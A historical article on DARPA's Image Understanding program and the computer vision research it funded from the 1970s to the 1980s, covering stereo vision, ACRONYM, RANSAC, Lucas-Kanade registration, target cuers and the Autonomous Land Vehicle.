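# DARPA's Image Understanding program and computer vision research from 1975

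## How the program began and whom it funded, 1971–1979

DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, started the Image Understanding program in 1975 to fund research at universities and companies on making computers interpret photographs and other images. The program was still running in 1998. Its early contractors included the artificial intelligence laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie-Mellon, where researchers were working out the basic methods of computer vision.

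ARPA became DARPA in 1972, though its staff kept using the old name for years. The program belonged to the agency's Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), which operated from 1962 to 1986. The historian Norberg (1997) writes in *DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation* that IPTO recruited its managers from the research community and gave them unusual freedom. These managers conceived, funded and monitored projects, and promoted the results. They aimed at specific objectives and did not see themselves as patrons of computing research in general.

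### Digital images and photo interpretation

A computer stores a photograph as a table of numbers. A scanner divides the picture into a grid of small cells, called pixels, and records the brightness of each one, often as one of 256 levels, which takes 8 bits. Aerial photographs made very large tables by the standards of the 1970s. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a report to DARPA, Raphael (1976) wrote that staff at SRI, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, put the effective resolution of their photographs at about 20,000 by 20,000 pixels, or 400 million numbers per picture. Scanning the whole collection at that resolution would have taken months and filled hundreds of reels of magnetic tape, so the staff scanned each photograph at 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and went back to the film when they needed detail. Even the reduced version filled their computer's memory, so they worked on it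 in pieces of 256 by 256 pixels.

People in the field distinguished two ways a computer might use such a table. Image processing turns one image into another, for example a sharper or more compact one, usually for a person to look at. Image understanding produces a description of which objects are in the scene and where they are.

Photo interpreters described scenes every day as they searched aerial and satellite photographs for things of military interest. SRI's staff visited the Strategic Air Command in Omaha to see how they worked. Two interpreters shared a station. One examined film on a light table through a stereo microscope while the other sat at a terminal, looked up known targets in a database, read out what the intelligence analysts wanted to know and typed in the answer, which was often just "no change". The computer held text and some maps, but no photographs. Counting and measuring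 everything at a newly found airfield took up to three hours. Military mapmakers needed about 75 hours to trace the roads, streams and buildings for a single topographic map in open country, and as many as 500 in a city.

Intelligence officials had tried to automate photo interpretation before. O'Connor (2023), in *Undercover Algorithm*, used declassified CIA files to reconstruct the National Photographic Interpretation Center's trial of the Perceptron, an early neural network, from 1963 to 1966. The Perceptron had 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid, and training adjusted its internal connections until it could tell simple patterns apart. The center's director, Arthur Lundahl, had understood by 1960 that his interpreters could not keep up with satellite film even by working overtime. His head of research, John Cain, hoped machines like the Perceptron would screen out images in which nothing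 had changed, along with the many near-repeats of the same target. His staff immediately saw that someone or something would first have to convert every image to a standard scale and orientation. In January 1966 the center awarded a new target-recognition contract that did not include the Perceptron, and the machine went to the Smithsonian the next year. O'Connor's explanation is that adequate processing speed, storage and training data were still decades away.

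### The Image Processing Program, 1971–1975

DARPA's own work on images started with sending them and cleaning them up. IPTO opened its Image Processing Program in August 1971 and closed it in September 1975. The fullest assessment is Small's *Image Processing Program Completion Report* (1978). Small worked for Science Applications, Inc., which also organised the later Image Understanding workshops under the same DARPA contract, so his approval of the successor program is less reliable than his often blunt remarks about the first one.

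Three universities took part. The University of Southern California (USC), under William Pratt, concentrated on compression, or reducing the number of bits needed to transmit a picture. The University of Utah, where Thomas Stockham became principal investigator, tried to restore and enhance images using a mathematical model of human vision. Purdue University joined in October 1973 with a smaller effort. DARPA added it partly out of a growing interest in machine analysis, but much of Purdue's work also went into compression and restoration.

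Compression works because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. One method, which Bell Laboratories had developed for its Picturephone, predicts each pixel from those next to it and transmits only the error. In 1971 it needed about 3 bits per pixel. A second method, from USC, transforms the whole image mathematically so that a few numbers hold most of the information, and transmits those numbers. It needed only 1 to 2 bits per pixel but much more computation. During the program, USC combined the two methods and stayed within that range with considerably less computation. Researchers reached about 0.4 bits per pixel, a twentieth of the 8 bits in an ordinary scan, by coding the magnitude and phase of an image's Fourier transform separately. They compressed colour images to 1 bit per pixel. Purdue worked on lossless codes and reached 2.5 bits per pixel on images for which the theoretical minimum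 was 2.4.

Restoration meant undoing blur. If $f$ is the sharp scene and $h$ is the smear that a single point of light leaves on the film, the recorded image is their convolution, $g = h * f$. The Fourier transform turns this into multiplication, $G = HF$. If the blur is known, one can in principle divide $G$ by $H$ and transform back, but the division magnifies the noise wherever $H$ is close to zero. Utah's researchers also worked on unknown blurs. Taking logarithms gives $\log G = \log H + \log F$, and averaging over many small segments of the picture leaves the blur term plus an average for the scene. Subtracting a scene average taken from an unblurred photograph of a similar scene gave the magnitude of the blur but not its phase. For three common kinds of blur the phase is known, so a program could pick the right correction and restore the image without human help.

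The quality of the pictures is harder to establish, because nobody in the program worked on measuring it and the researchers compared methods by looking at the results. The bit rates therefore depend on the investigators' unstated judgment that the quality was acceptable. Small pointed out that the most pleasing image may not be the one in which a camouflaged installation is easiest to spot.

Machine interpretation got little attention, and Utah confined its pattern recognition to speech. Small called nearly all of the interpretation work preliminary and thought some researchers had only been learning the subject. He singled out two results: a way of finding the boundary between areas that differ only in texture, and a method of segmentation, the division of an image into regions meant to correspond to objects or surfaces. The segmentation program grew each region by testing whether the next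 points were statistically like those already inside, so its regions always had closed outlines. It tested only the average and spread of brightness.

Small did not take this as evidence that machines could not interpret images, since hardly anyone had tried. By his account, the remedy was to bring in different researchers. The Image Processing Program had relied on signal-processing engineers, and in 1975 DARPA replaced it with a program that also included artificial intelligence researchers. USC and Purdue moved to the new program, while Utah received money to finish its existing work.

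### The workshop of March 1975

IPTO held a preliminary workshop on 6 and 7 March 1975 to set goals for the new program. According to minutes quoted by Baumann (1978) in *Image Understanding Workshop*, J. C. R. Licklider, then IPTO's director, said that DARPA would pay for general technology that the armed services could apply to their own problems without much further research, but not for "the engineering of specific solutions to specific problems". He also required the program to demonstrate after five years that "an important DOD problem has been solved".

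These two demands conflict, because a laboratory that builds general methods may have nothing finished to show in five years, while one that works on a single military problem may produce something of no use elsewhere. Licklider's answer was to drive general research "in particular directions", and the program manager, Lieutenant Colonel David Carlstrom, suggested six possible areas: photo intelligence, geophysical images from satellites such as Landsat, cartography, meteorology, remotely piloted vehicles and surveillance.

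### Pressure for defence relevance

The workshop did not settle whether the program would go ahead. Over the Easter weekend a few weeks later, Licklider wrote a long message to the heads of the main artificial intelligence laboratories, among them John McCarthy at Stanford, Patrick Winston at MIT, Allen Newell at Carnegie-Mellon and Nils Nilsson at SRI. He sent it on 2 April, after another meeting with DARPA's new director, George Heilmeier. Licklider reported that Heilmeier wanted to know who in the Defense Department needed each piece of research and would put up money for it. DARPA had spent more than $50 million on artificial intelligence in a little over ten years, and when asked what they had got for it, most defence officials said they did not know.

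Licklider hoped image understanding would lead to automatic photo interpretation. Heilmeier's list of important things that IPTO could do for the department ranged from reading Morse code through noise to helping with sonar, but it did not include images. His office did want to put the existing work on coding, enhancing and restoring images to practical use. Before starting a program in interpretation, IPTO would have to show that the idea was plausible, and it would have to fund any applied work from a total budget no larger than the previous year's.

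McCarthy's laboratory felt the effect that summer. On 25 August a DARPA official, copying Licklider, sent him a first reaction to Stanford's new proposal. The proposal asked for far more than DARPA had budgeted, and headquarters was unwilling to spend so much on formal reasoning because work on understanding mathematical proofs had little bearing on defence. The official's only encouraging remark was that Stanford's "reorientation" of the vision part was very helpful. Two days later Dave Russell of IPTO told McCarthy that a decision would have to wait for a budget review with the director on 3 September.

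Nilsson (2010), in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that DARPA's support for artificial intelligence suffered under Heilmeier and named the speech understanding program as a major casualty. In Licklider's less one-sided account from the time, Heilmeier wanted other agencies, such as the National Science Foundation, to carry more of the basic research. He was not yet cutting the field's overall budget, but he was making the same money cover applications too. Licklider also conceded that IPTO's ties to the rest of the Defense Department had always been weak and that his staff were already trying to improve them. Heilmeier seems to have increased a pressure that existed before him, which the image understanding program survived and the speech program did not.

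SRI's case supports that reading. From October 1973 its researchers had been building a "computer-based consultant", a system that would talk a person through a practical task. Nilsson (2013) recalled in *Consulting Systems* that they chose equipment maintenance and repair partly to satisfy DARPA's interest in military applications. SRI had planned the work as the start of a five-year effort, but Raphael recorded that the institute ended it early in 1975 "at ARPA's request". SRI and DARPA then agreed on two new subjects, decision aids for military command and interactive aids for cartography and photo interpretation. SRI's DARPA contracts for artificial intelligence, which covered more than vision, came to $750,837 for the year from October 1974 and $349,333 for the eight months after that.

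The change was abrupt for the vision researchers, whose previous system had looked for telephones and table tops in pictures of rooms. They now collected aerial photographs of Oakland, including its harbour, railyards and naval air station, and visited mapping agencies to learn what the work involved. Barrow (1977), in *Interactive Aids For Cartography and Photo Interpretation*, wrote that the switch "entailed general familiarization with the new domains". The group thought full automation impractical and proposed a system that would work alongside a human interpreter and take advice, which was less than Licklider had hoped for.

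SRI's researchers also explained the scientific hypothesis behind the new program. After almost twenty years of mostly military funding, image processing had produced methods that were either unreliable or too narrow, which they blamed on poor use of knowledge about the scene. Searching a whole photograph for box cars is hard, but if a map shows where the rails run, the program need only search along a line. Similarly, checking whether a ship is still in port becomes fairly easy once the program has found the right pier.

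The evidence from MIT and Maryland is thinner. In June 1975, Winston asked DARPA, in *Proposal to the Advanced Research Projects Agency*, to support a computer designed for the programming language LISP, basic research in artificial intelligence, work on large databases and "intelligent terminals", and applications of computer vision and robotic manipulation. Licklider had said in April that databases and terminals had clear applications, and vision now appeared under "applications". Winston had received Licklider's message, so the match is probably not a coincidence, though the same subjects may have interested MIT anyway. At the University of Maryland, Azriel Rosenfeld sent DARPA a 25-page proposal on 28 July, catalogued as *Proposal to ARPA and "Computer Vision"* (1975). Milgram and Rosenfeld later described, in *Object Detection in Infrared Images*, a two-year Maryland project for DARPA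 and the Army's Night Vision Laboratory on finding tanks and trucks in infrared pictures.

### Contractors and workshops to 1978

By May 1978 the program had thirteen contractors: seven universities, five companies and SRI, by then called SRI International. Baumann listed them in the proceedings of that month's workshop, and the papers there give an idea of each contractor's work.

| Contractor | Work presented in May 1978 |
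|---|---|
| University of Southern California | Restoring images; matching views taken from very different orientations |
| University of Maryland | Detecting and classifying targets in infrared images |
| Purdue University | Recognising shapes by grammar-like rules; infrared targets |
| Carnegie-Mellon University | Data structures for images; aspects of image understanding common to all tasks |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Removing stripes from satellite images; perception of motion |
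| Stanford University | Recognising objects from stored models; computing depth from two views |
| University of Rochester | Computer systems to support image understanding |
| SRI International | Following roads in aerial photographs |
| Hughes Research Laboratories | Chips for "smart" sensors |
| Westinghouse | Hardware for pointing out targets to an operator |
| Honeywell | Automatic screening of images for targets |
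| Control Data Corporation | A computer for symbolic processing |
| Lockheed Missiles and Space Company | No paper |

Few of the university papers dealt with weapons or military tasks, while three of the companies were working on sensors and targets. In 1976 Carlstrom put a university and a company on the same team. Maryland devised methods for finding targets, Westinghouse designed the circuits, and the Night Vision Laboratory monitored the work for the Army.

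The workshops served the same purpose on a larger scale. The program held them about twice a year, and a different laboratory hosted each one. Winston's laboratory at MIT hosted the seventh on 3 and 4 May 1978, at a motor lodge in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Researchers gave technical papers in sessions on hardware, systems and techniques, and the principal investigators reported on their last six months. Several groups showed working demonstrations, and visitors could tour the MIT laboratory. Officers and officials from the Army, Navy, Air Force and other agencies attended. Baumann, who organised the meetings, said they were meant to help the research groups exchange results with each other and ideas with users.

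Attendance grew from 31 at the founding meeting in March 1975 to 50 during the first year of research and 72 by the end of the second. Baumann hoped that this reflected the program's emphasis on "demonstrable and real world results". It may also reflect a longer list of contractors, and he did not say how many of the 72 came from the armed services. Baumann reckoned the program was halfway through its five years, which put Licklider's demonstration about two and a half years away, but his foreword did not name a defence problem for the demonstration to solve.

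## Stereo, object recognition and image matching in the funded laboratories, 1977–1981

By November 1979 the program had a candidate for its demonstration, a system to automate mapping and charting. Baumann reported in the proceedings of that month's workshop that Lieutenant Colonel Larry Druffel, who now managed the program, was planning it. A mapmaker working from aerial photographs has to know where the camera was, how far away the ground is and what stands on it. Four laboratories produced methods for parts of this job between 1977 and 1981, though not all of them intended their work for mapping. The stereo work at MIT, for example, began as a theory of human vision.

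### Depth from two views

When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift further across the picture than distant ones. Stereo vision turns this shift, which researchers call disparity, into distance. Suppose two cameras face the same way, a distance $B$ apart, and each has focal length $f$. A point at distance $Z$ that lies $X$ to the right of the first camera's line of sight appears $fX/Z$ from the centre of the first image. The second camera stands $B$ further to the right, so the same point appears at $f(X-B)/Z$ in its image. Subtracting one position from the other gives a disparity of $d = fB/Z$, and therefore

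$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}.$$

If the focal length is 1,000 pixels, the cameras are 0.5 m apart and the point shifts by 10 pixels between the two images, its distance is 1,000 × 0.5 / 10 = 50 m. A one-pixel error in the shift would put the point at about 45 m or 56 m.

A program can easily calculate depth from two images once it knows which point in one corresponds to which point in the other. Marr and Poggio (1979), in *A computational theory of human stereo vision*, illustrated the difficulty of matching points with four identical dots in each eye's view. Any dot on the left could match any dot on the right, which gives 16 possible pairs, 12 of them false. People can still see depth in pairs of random-dot patterns that contain no recognisable objects, so the brain must be able to find the right pairs without first knowing what it is looking at.

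David Marr, at MIT, and Tomaso Poggio, then at a Max Planck institute in Tübingen, based their solution on two facts about the physical world. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, so each feature in an image should have at most one disparity. Surfaces are also mostly smooth, so disparity should change gradually except at object boundaries. Other researchers, and Marr and Poggio in 1976, had built similar rules into computer models of human stereo vision, but nobody had shown that any of these models worked on natural images.

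The new theory reduced the number of false matches by starting with blurred images. Poggio (1981), in *Marr's Approach to Vision*, explained how the program finds edges. Brightness changes sharply at an edge, so its first derivative peaks and its second derivative passes through zero. A single filter, written $\nabla^2 G$, blurs the image with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) average and takes the second derivative, and the program marks an edge wherever the result changes sign. A wide filter leaves only the coarse edges. These lie far apart, so the program can search a wide range of shifts with few false matches, but it can estimate the shift only roughly. A narrow filter locates fine edges precisely, but they lie so close together that a wide search would produce many false matches. Marr and Poggio therefore used the rough estimate to bring the images nearly into line, then matched the fine edges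 over a small range of shifts. They proposed that people do the same by turning their eyes.

Eric Grimson wrote the stereo program at MIT, partly with DARPA money. *Computational Experiments with a Feature Based Stereo Algorithm* (Grimson, 1984) describes the original version and his later changes. The original used filters 9, 18, 36 and 72 pixels wide. For each edge in the left image, it searched the same row of the right image, within one filter width of the expected position. A matching edge had to change between dark and light in the same direction and run at roughly the same angle. If several edges qualified, the program chose the one that agreed with most nearby matches, and if none did, it left the point undecided.

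The program then checked what share of the edges in each region had matches. Almost all should match when the images are nearly aligned, but about 70 percent match by chance even when the images are badly misaligned. The program therefore accepted a region only if its share was well above 70 percent, and then used the accepted disparities to align the images for the next, finer filter.

On standard random-dot patterns, the program made fewer than one error per thousand matches. When Grimson added noise or made the two patterns differ, the error rate rose to about 1 percent and the program matched fewer points. He also tried photographs of a coffee jar, a basketball game, a metal sculpture and part of the surface of Mars. The results looked good, but he could not measure the errors because he had not controlled the camera positions. None of the images was an aerial photograph of the kind mapmakers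 used.

Most mistakes occurred where one object stood in front of another. If half of a region lies on a surface outside the search range, 70 percent of the points in that half can still match by chance. That brings the total for the region to 85 percent (half of 100 plus half of 70), and the program may accept the chance matches. Long, thin objects above a background were especially difficult, and Grimson's example was a motorway interchange seen from the air. The program also assumed that matching points lay on exactly the same row, but small distortions in a real camera can shift them up or down by about a pixel.

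Experiments with aerial photographs led Grimson to change the program. The 1984 version followed each edge along its length and kept only long runs of matches, because an edge usually belongs to one surface even when the area around it does not. It also searched for matches a row or two above and below. In a test on wooden blocks about 1.5 m from the cameras, the computed distances were off by about 15 mm, or 1 percent, and Grimson thought most of the error came from imprecise measurements of the cameras. By then he had run the program on aerial pictures of open terrain and buildings.

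Speed was another obstacle, since each filter combined hundreds of pixels to produce one output value. Hughes Research Laboratories designed a chip that included a 26-by-26-pixel filter for Marr's edge descriptions and was meant to run at television speed. In November 1979 Hughes had just begun testing it.

### ACRONYM and object models

Grimson's program measured the distance to an edge without identifying the object it belonged to. Researchers at Stanford worked on identifying objects with model-based vision, in which a program compares image features with stored geometric descriptions of objects. Rodney Brooks, Russell Greiner and Thomas Binford described their system, which they later named ACRONYM, in the workshop proceedings of May 1978.

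ACRONYM built its objects from generalised cylinders. A generalised cylinder is the solid made by sweeping a flat shape, such as a circle, along a line while the shape stays the same size, grows or shrinks. A circle of constant size makes a tube, which can represent an aircraft's fuselage, and a shrinking circle makes a nose cone. A flattened shape that narrows as it moves makes a wing. The idea was several years old at Stanford, and VisionBib's bibliography *Generalized Cylinders, Medial Axis Descriptions* lists Gerald Agin's 1972 thesis among the early work. In ACRONYM the user could leave a length or width as a range, so one model described a whole family of aircraft.

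*The ACRONYM Model-Based Vision System* (Brooks, Greiner and Binford, 1979) describes how the system used a set of rules to work out from the model how an object would look from a particular viewpoint. A second part of the system then searched for that appearance in an image that other programs had reduced to simple features, mainly "ribbons", which were pairs of roughly parallel edges such as the two sides of a fuselage seen from above. *The role of models in automated scene analysis* describes the last stage, in which the system used the geometry of the camera and the model to discard combinations of ribbons that no real object could have produced.

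As an invented example, suppose a fuselage is 60 m long and 6 m wide, each wing is 30 m long, and a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels looks straight down from between 1,000 and 2,000 m. The fuselage should appear as a ribbon 30 to 60 pixels long and a tenth as wide. If the system finds one 40 pixels long, the camera must be at 1,000 × 60 / 40 = 1,500 m. At that height, a wing should be about 20 pixels long and touch the fuselage, so a 35-pixel ribbon beside it is probably something else, perhaps a road marking. Each match narrows the range for the next, so the system can start without the camera's exact height.

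Later researchers found several weaknesses in ACRONYM. Generalised cylinders cannot describe complicated objects precisely, and *The role of models in automated scene analysis* adds that ACRONYM recognised objects without building a three-dimensional description of the scene. According to *Generic object recognition using multiple representations*, it performed poorly with shadows and clutter and could not improve its own models. It also reasoned about general and specific types together, so if it failed to recognise a wide-bodied jet, it would also miss a Boeing 747. Its difficulty with shadows and clutter is the most serious of these weaknesses for military use, because both are common in aerial photographs.

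### RANSAC and the position of the camera

SRI had proposed using a map to guide a program's search, but the program must first line the map up with the photograph. Tenenbaum, Barrow and colleagues (1980), in *Map-Guided Interpretation Of Remotely-Sensed Imagery*, described a system for repeatedly checking known sites on the ground. It predicted where features on the map should appear in a new photograph and adjusted its estimate of the camera's position until the predictions matched the photograph. To do this automatically, a program has to recognise landmarks, and some of the landmarks it reports will be wrong.

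Least squares, the usual way to fit a model to measurements, minimizes the sum of the squared errors. Because it uses every measurement, one gross error can spoil the result. Fischler and Bolles (1981), in *Random Sample Consensus*, showed this with seven points, six of them close to a straight line and one far away. A common remedy was to fit a line to all the points, discard the one that fitted worst and repeat. In their example, this removed three good points and kept the bad one, because the bad point had pulled the line towards itself.

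Martin Fischler and Robert Bolles began from the opposite end, with as few points as possible. Their method, RANSAC, which Fischler and Bolles had already included in the proceedings of the program's 1980 workshop, runs as follows:

1. Pick at random the smallest number of data points that determines an answer, for example two points for a line.
2. Compute the answer from those points alone.
3. Count how many of the other points agree with it to within a set tolerance.
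4. If enough agree, compute a better answer from all the agreeing points, usually by least squares, and stop.
5. Otherwise pick a new sample. After a fixed number of trials, use the answer with the most support or report failure.

The number of trials follows from simple probability. If a fraction $w$ of the data is correct and each sample has $n$ points, the chance that a whole sample is correct is about $w^n$. The chance that $k$ samples in a row all contain an error is $(1-w^n)^k$. To have a probability $p$ of drawing at least one clean sample, set this equal to $1-p$ and solve for $k$:

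$$k = \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-w^n)}.$$

If half the matches are correct and each sample has three points, 99 percent confidence requires $k = \log 0.01 / \log 0.875 \approx 34.5$, or 35 trials. The number of trials does not depend on the total number of landmarks, but it rises steeply with sample size, to 293 for samples of six at the same confidence.

Fischler and Bolles therefore needed to know how few landmarks could fix a camera's position. One or two leave infinitely many possibilities. With three, the map gives the distance between each pair of landmarks, and the photograph gives the angle between them as seen from the camera. If $a$ and $b$ are the unknown distances from the camera to landmarks A and B, the law of cosines gives

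$$R_{AB}^2 = a^2 + b^2 - 2ab\cos\theta_{AB},$$

where $R_{AB}$ is the distance between the landmarks and $\theta_{AB}$ the angle. The other two pairs give similar equations, which makes three equations for three unknown distances. They can have as many as four physically possible solutions, and Fischler and Bolles wrote that the existing literature gave no hint of this. RANSAC could deal with the ambiguity by testing each solution against the remaining landmarks.

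They first compared the method with the discard-the-worst approach on 20 landmarks, five of them misplaced by more than 10 pixels. The older approach stopped with three of the errors still in its data, while RANSAC found the correct position from its second sample. In 50 artificial problems with 30 landmarks each, RANSAC never included a gross error in its final set, though it sometimes left out a few good landmarks. The program took about a second for each camera position it considered.

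The only real photograph was an aerial view from about 4,000 feet, with each pixel covering roughly 2 feet of ground. An existing matching program located 25 landmarks, three of them incorrectly. From its first sample, RANSAC identified 17 of the 22 correct landmarks and then the other five. The estimated uncertainty in the camera's position was 6.4 feet in one horizontal direction, 0.1 feet in the other and 2.1 feet in height. This was an easy case because, with only three errors in 25, a random sample of three has a 67 percent chance of containing no errors. The artificial problems, some with about 40 percent errors, are better evidence that the method tolerates bad data.

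RANSAC's user must still choose the tolerance and the required level of agreement, and estimate $w$. The method needs more trials when fewer matches are correct. If one in five is correct, samples of three require 574 trials for 99 percent confidence. The method also assumes that the errors are inconsistent with one another. If a program mistook one row of identical buildings for the next, all the landmarks on that row could be wrong by the same amount and would support the same false position.

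### Aligning images by their brightness

The landmarks in SRI's aerial test came from correlation, which slides a small patch over an image and measures the match at every position. This is slow because matching a patch of 100 by 100 pixels at 20 by 20 possible positions takes 4 million pixel comparisons. At Carnegie-Mellon, Bruce Lucas and Takeo Kanade found a way to calculate the shift from the slope of the brightness. They published it twice in 1981, and presented the fuller version, *An Iterative Image Registration Technique with an Application to Stereo Vision* (Lucas and Kanade, 1981), at DARPA's Image Understanding Workshop in April.

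Take a single row of pixels. Let $F(x)$ be its brightness in one image and $G(x) = F(x+h)$ its brightness in the other, where $h$ is the unknown shift. For a small shift, $F(x+h)$ is close to $F(x) + hF'(x)$, where $F'$ is the slope. The total squared difference between the images is then approximately

$$E = \sum_x \left[F(x) + hF'(x) - G(x)\right]^2.$$

The best shift makes $E$ as small as possible. Setting its derivative with respect to $h$ to zero gives

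$$\sum_x 2F'(x)\left[F(x) + hF'(x) - G(x)\right] = 0,$$

and rearranging gives

$$h = \frac{\sum_x F'(x)\left[G(x)-F(x)\right]}{\sum_x F'(x)^2}.$$

For $F(x) = 2x$ and $G(x) = 2x+1$, the slope is 2 and the difference in brightness is 1 everywhere. Each pixel adds 2 to the top of the fraction and 4 to the bottom, so $h = 0.5$ for any number of pixels. This is exact because $F(x+0.5) = 2x+1 = G(x)$.

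The first answer is exact here because the profile is a straight line. On a curve, the slope changes between $x$ and $x+h$, so the calculation has to be repeated. For example, if $F(x) = x^2$ and $G(x) = (x+1)^2$, the true shift is 1. At the single point $x = 1$, the slope of $F$ is 2 and the difference in brightness is 4 − 1 = 3, so the first estimate is 1.5. Once $F$ is shifted by 1.5, its slope at that point is 5 and the remaining difference is 4 − 6.25 = −2.25, which corrects the estimate to 1.05. A third step gives 1.0006.

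Repeating the estimate improves it only if the first guess is close enough. Lucas and Kanade showed that, for a brightness profile shaped like a sine wave, the method converges when the initial error is less than half a wavelength. Stripes that repeat every 20 pixels must therefore start less than 10 pixels out of line. Smoothing the images extends this range by removing the short waves, but the loss of detail makes the match less accurate. They recommended starting with smoothed images and then refining the result on sharper ones, much as Marr and Poggio had done with edges.

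In two dimensions, the same derivation gives a pair of equations for the horizontal and vertical shifts, and Lucas and Kanade extended it to rotation, stretching and changes in brightness or contrast. The method needs brightness to vary within the patch. A blank patch has no slope, so the formula divides zero by zero, and a patch of vertical stripes looks the same however far it moves up or down.

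They tested it on one stereo pair, adjusting distance directly instead of shift. They marked two regions by hand and guessed that both were 7.0 units away, where one unit was the distance between the cameras. After seven rounds the estimates had settled at 6.05 and 5.86. They then marked five smaller features in sharper versions of the images and started each from the distance estimated for the region around it. Five rounds gave distances between 5.77 and 6.09, and four more on the sharpest images gave 5.77 to 5.98.

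The figures show that the method converged from a poor guess, but they are weak evidence of its accuracy because Lucas and Kanade did not compare them with measured distances. A person had to choose the features, supply the first guess, and match the points used to find the camera positions. Lucas and Kanade listed automatic feature selection as future work, along with handling the sudden changes of depth at the edges of objects, where Grimson's program had made most of its mistakes.

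## Attempts to put the research to military use, 1976–1998

Researchers ran the stereo, recognition and matching programs in laboratories, mostly on pictures they had chosen themselves. Maryland and Westinghouse began working in 1976 on a device for aircrews, and DARPA made three larger attempts at military use over the next two decades.

### A target cuer for infrared images

A target cuer examines the picture from an infrared (heat) sensor and alerts the operator to possible targets with a sound or a marker on the screen. The operator then decides whether each one is a tank, a truck or nothing. Thomas Willett and Glenn Tisdale of Westinghouse reviewed the 21-month project in Baumann's proceedings for May 1978. They envisioned using cuers in helicopters, fast aircraft and the ground stations of remotely piloted vehicles, and thought a cuer might eventually guide a missile without a human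 observer.

Too many false alarms would waste the time a cuer was supposed to save. The Army's Night Vision Laboratory had calculated how many a helicopter crew could tolerate if it had 20 seconds to search a wide area, or about 0.7 seconds per frame. The operator needed 0.2 seconds to dismiss each false alarm and another 0.2 to react before moving to the next frame. If the cuer processed 3 frames a second, the crew could accept 0.5 false alarms per frame, and at 10 frames a second, 1.8. At the faster rate, processing took 0.1 seconds, the false alarms 0.36 and the operator's reaction 0.2, which left a few hundredths of a second to turn the sensor.

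Maryland's method first replaced each pixel with the median of the 5-by-5 block around it, which removed specks of noise. It then found edges by comparing neighbouring blocks, and thinned them to lines. Separately, it divided the picture at each of five brightness levels and treated the connected areas as possible objects. It scored each level by how well the outlines of these areas matched the edges, since a real object should have an edge along its outline.

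Westinghouse built one component of this design, a chip that sorts numbers by size, because four of the five main steps needed sorting. In the autumn of 1977, visitors to the program's workshop at Stanford set ten numbers on thumbwheels and watched them come out in order on an oscilloscope. Willett and Tisdale estimated that the whole cuer would need 11¼ by 7½ inches of silicon, which could be cut up and stacked into a block of 3 by 3 by 6 inches. The estimate left out the timing circuits and the final classifier. They put the price at $20,000 to $50,000 per unit with conventional parts and perhaps $1,000 to $5,000 with special chips, after a development program costing millions.

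Nobody had built a complete cuer by May 1978, and Willett and Tisdale recommended making and testing more of its parts next. Hughes Research Laboratories got further with simpler operations. According to its paper in Baumann's proceedings for November 1979, Hughes had put a chip that worked on 3-by-3 blocks of pixels into a demonstration processor for the Night Vision Laboratory, and the processor could keep up with live video. The processor carried out early steps such as local averaging and did not identify targets.

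### The Image Understanding Testbed

The mapping system Druffel was planning for Licklider's five-year demonstration appears to have become the Image Understanding Testbed, which DARPA and the Defense Mapping Agency set up at SRI. Its main purpose, according to Hanson's *Overview of the Image Understanding Testbed* (1983), was to transfer methods from DARPA's laboratories to the mapping agency and other defence organisations.

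The laboratories had written their programs in different languages for different machines. SRI collected some of the more mature programs and adapted them to run on one system, the Testbed, so that an organisation with a copy could try them on its own photographs and add new ones later. The collection included programs for segmenting images, tracing roads and other lines, computing depth from stereo pairs, and recognising classes of three-dimensional objects by rules, as ACRONYM did.

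The Army's Engineer Topographic Laboratories at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, received a copy of the Image Understanding Testbed under a $793,652 DARPA contract that ran from July 1982 to June 1985. *Installing a Copy of the ARPA/DMA Image Understanding Testbed* (Hanson, 1985) describes the work. SRI bought and installed a VAX computer, an image processor, a film scanner and other equipment, adapted the software and trained the staff. During the project, much of SRI's own vision research moved to computers designed for the programming language LISP. The Army laboratory bought several of these with its own money, and SRI spent much of the final phase helping the Army staff use them.

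The Army laboratory founded a Center for Artificial Intelligence in October 1983 and built it around the Testbed. Its research projects included detecting changes in aerial photographs, estimating motion, simulating terrain and planning battles. Hanson concluded that the staff could now evaluate current methods and experiment with them, but he gave no figures for accuracy or for time saved in making a map. The Testbed let military researchers find out whether the methods were useful, a more modest achievement than the solved problem Licklider had wanted.

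### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

In 1983 DARPA launched Strategic Computing, a ten-year program for machine intelligence. IPTO continued to pay for basic research through the Image Understanding program, while Strategic Computing gave many of the same laboratories additional money for vision that would work on a moving vehicle. Ronald Ohlander, a naval officer with a doctorate in computer vision from Carnegie-Mellon, managed both efforts. DARPA's annual spending in his area, which covered all of artificial intelligence, rose from $14 million to $44 million. Unlike the Image Understanding program, the new contracts required working software within two years.

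The vehicle belonged to another DARPA office, under Clinton Kelly. Robert Kahn, IPTO's director, had originally proposed an underwater vehicle, which would have had few obstacles to avoid, but the Navy already had secret projects of that kind. Kelly asked vision researchers how fast they could progress and, by his own account, added about 20 percent to their answers. They objected, and still considered the final compromise schedule too hard. DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision would need 10 to 100 billion computer instructions a second, while the machines of 1983 could execute 30 to 40 million.

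In August 1984 Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won a $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle near Denver. It built an eight-wheeled box 14 feet long, with a video camera at the front and room for racks of computers. Maryland supplied the first road-following software. It traced both edges of the road in the image, calculated points along the centre and placed them on a three-dimensional grid. A second program compared these points with earlier ones and planned a path, and a third steered. If the points looked wrong or the vision program found none, the vehicle could continue from stored data.

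| Demonstration | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow a mostly straight paved road for 1 km, driving blind for at most a quarter of the way | 1,016 m in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 km/h, including 870 m by sight |
| November 1985 | Drive at up to 10 km/h, take a sharp curve, stop at a junction, turn round and return, all by sight | Completed, but the vehicle often behaved erratically |
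| November 1987 | Reach 20 km/h, average 10 km/h and avoid obstacles | Reached 20 km/h, averaged 14 km/h and steered round plastic bins at up to 8 km/h |

A laser range finder, added for the second demonstration, measured the distance to the ground and helped locate the road. In the summer of 1987, a team from Hughes used the vehicle for the first cross-country drive in which an autonomous vehicle chose its own route. The vehicle had a digital map and used its sensors to avoid gullies, bushes and rocks.

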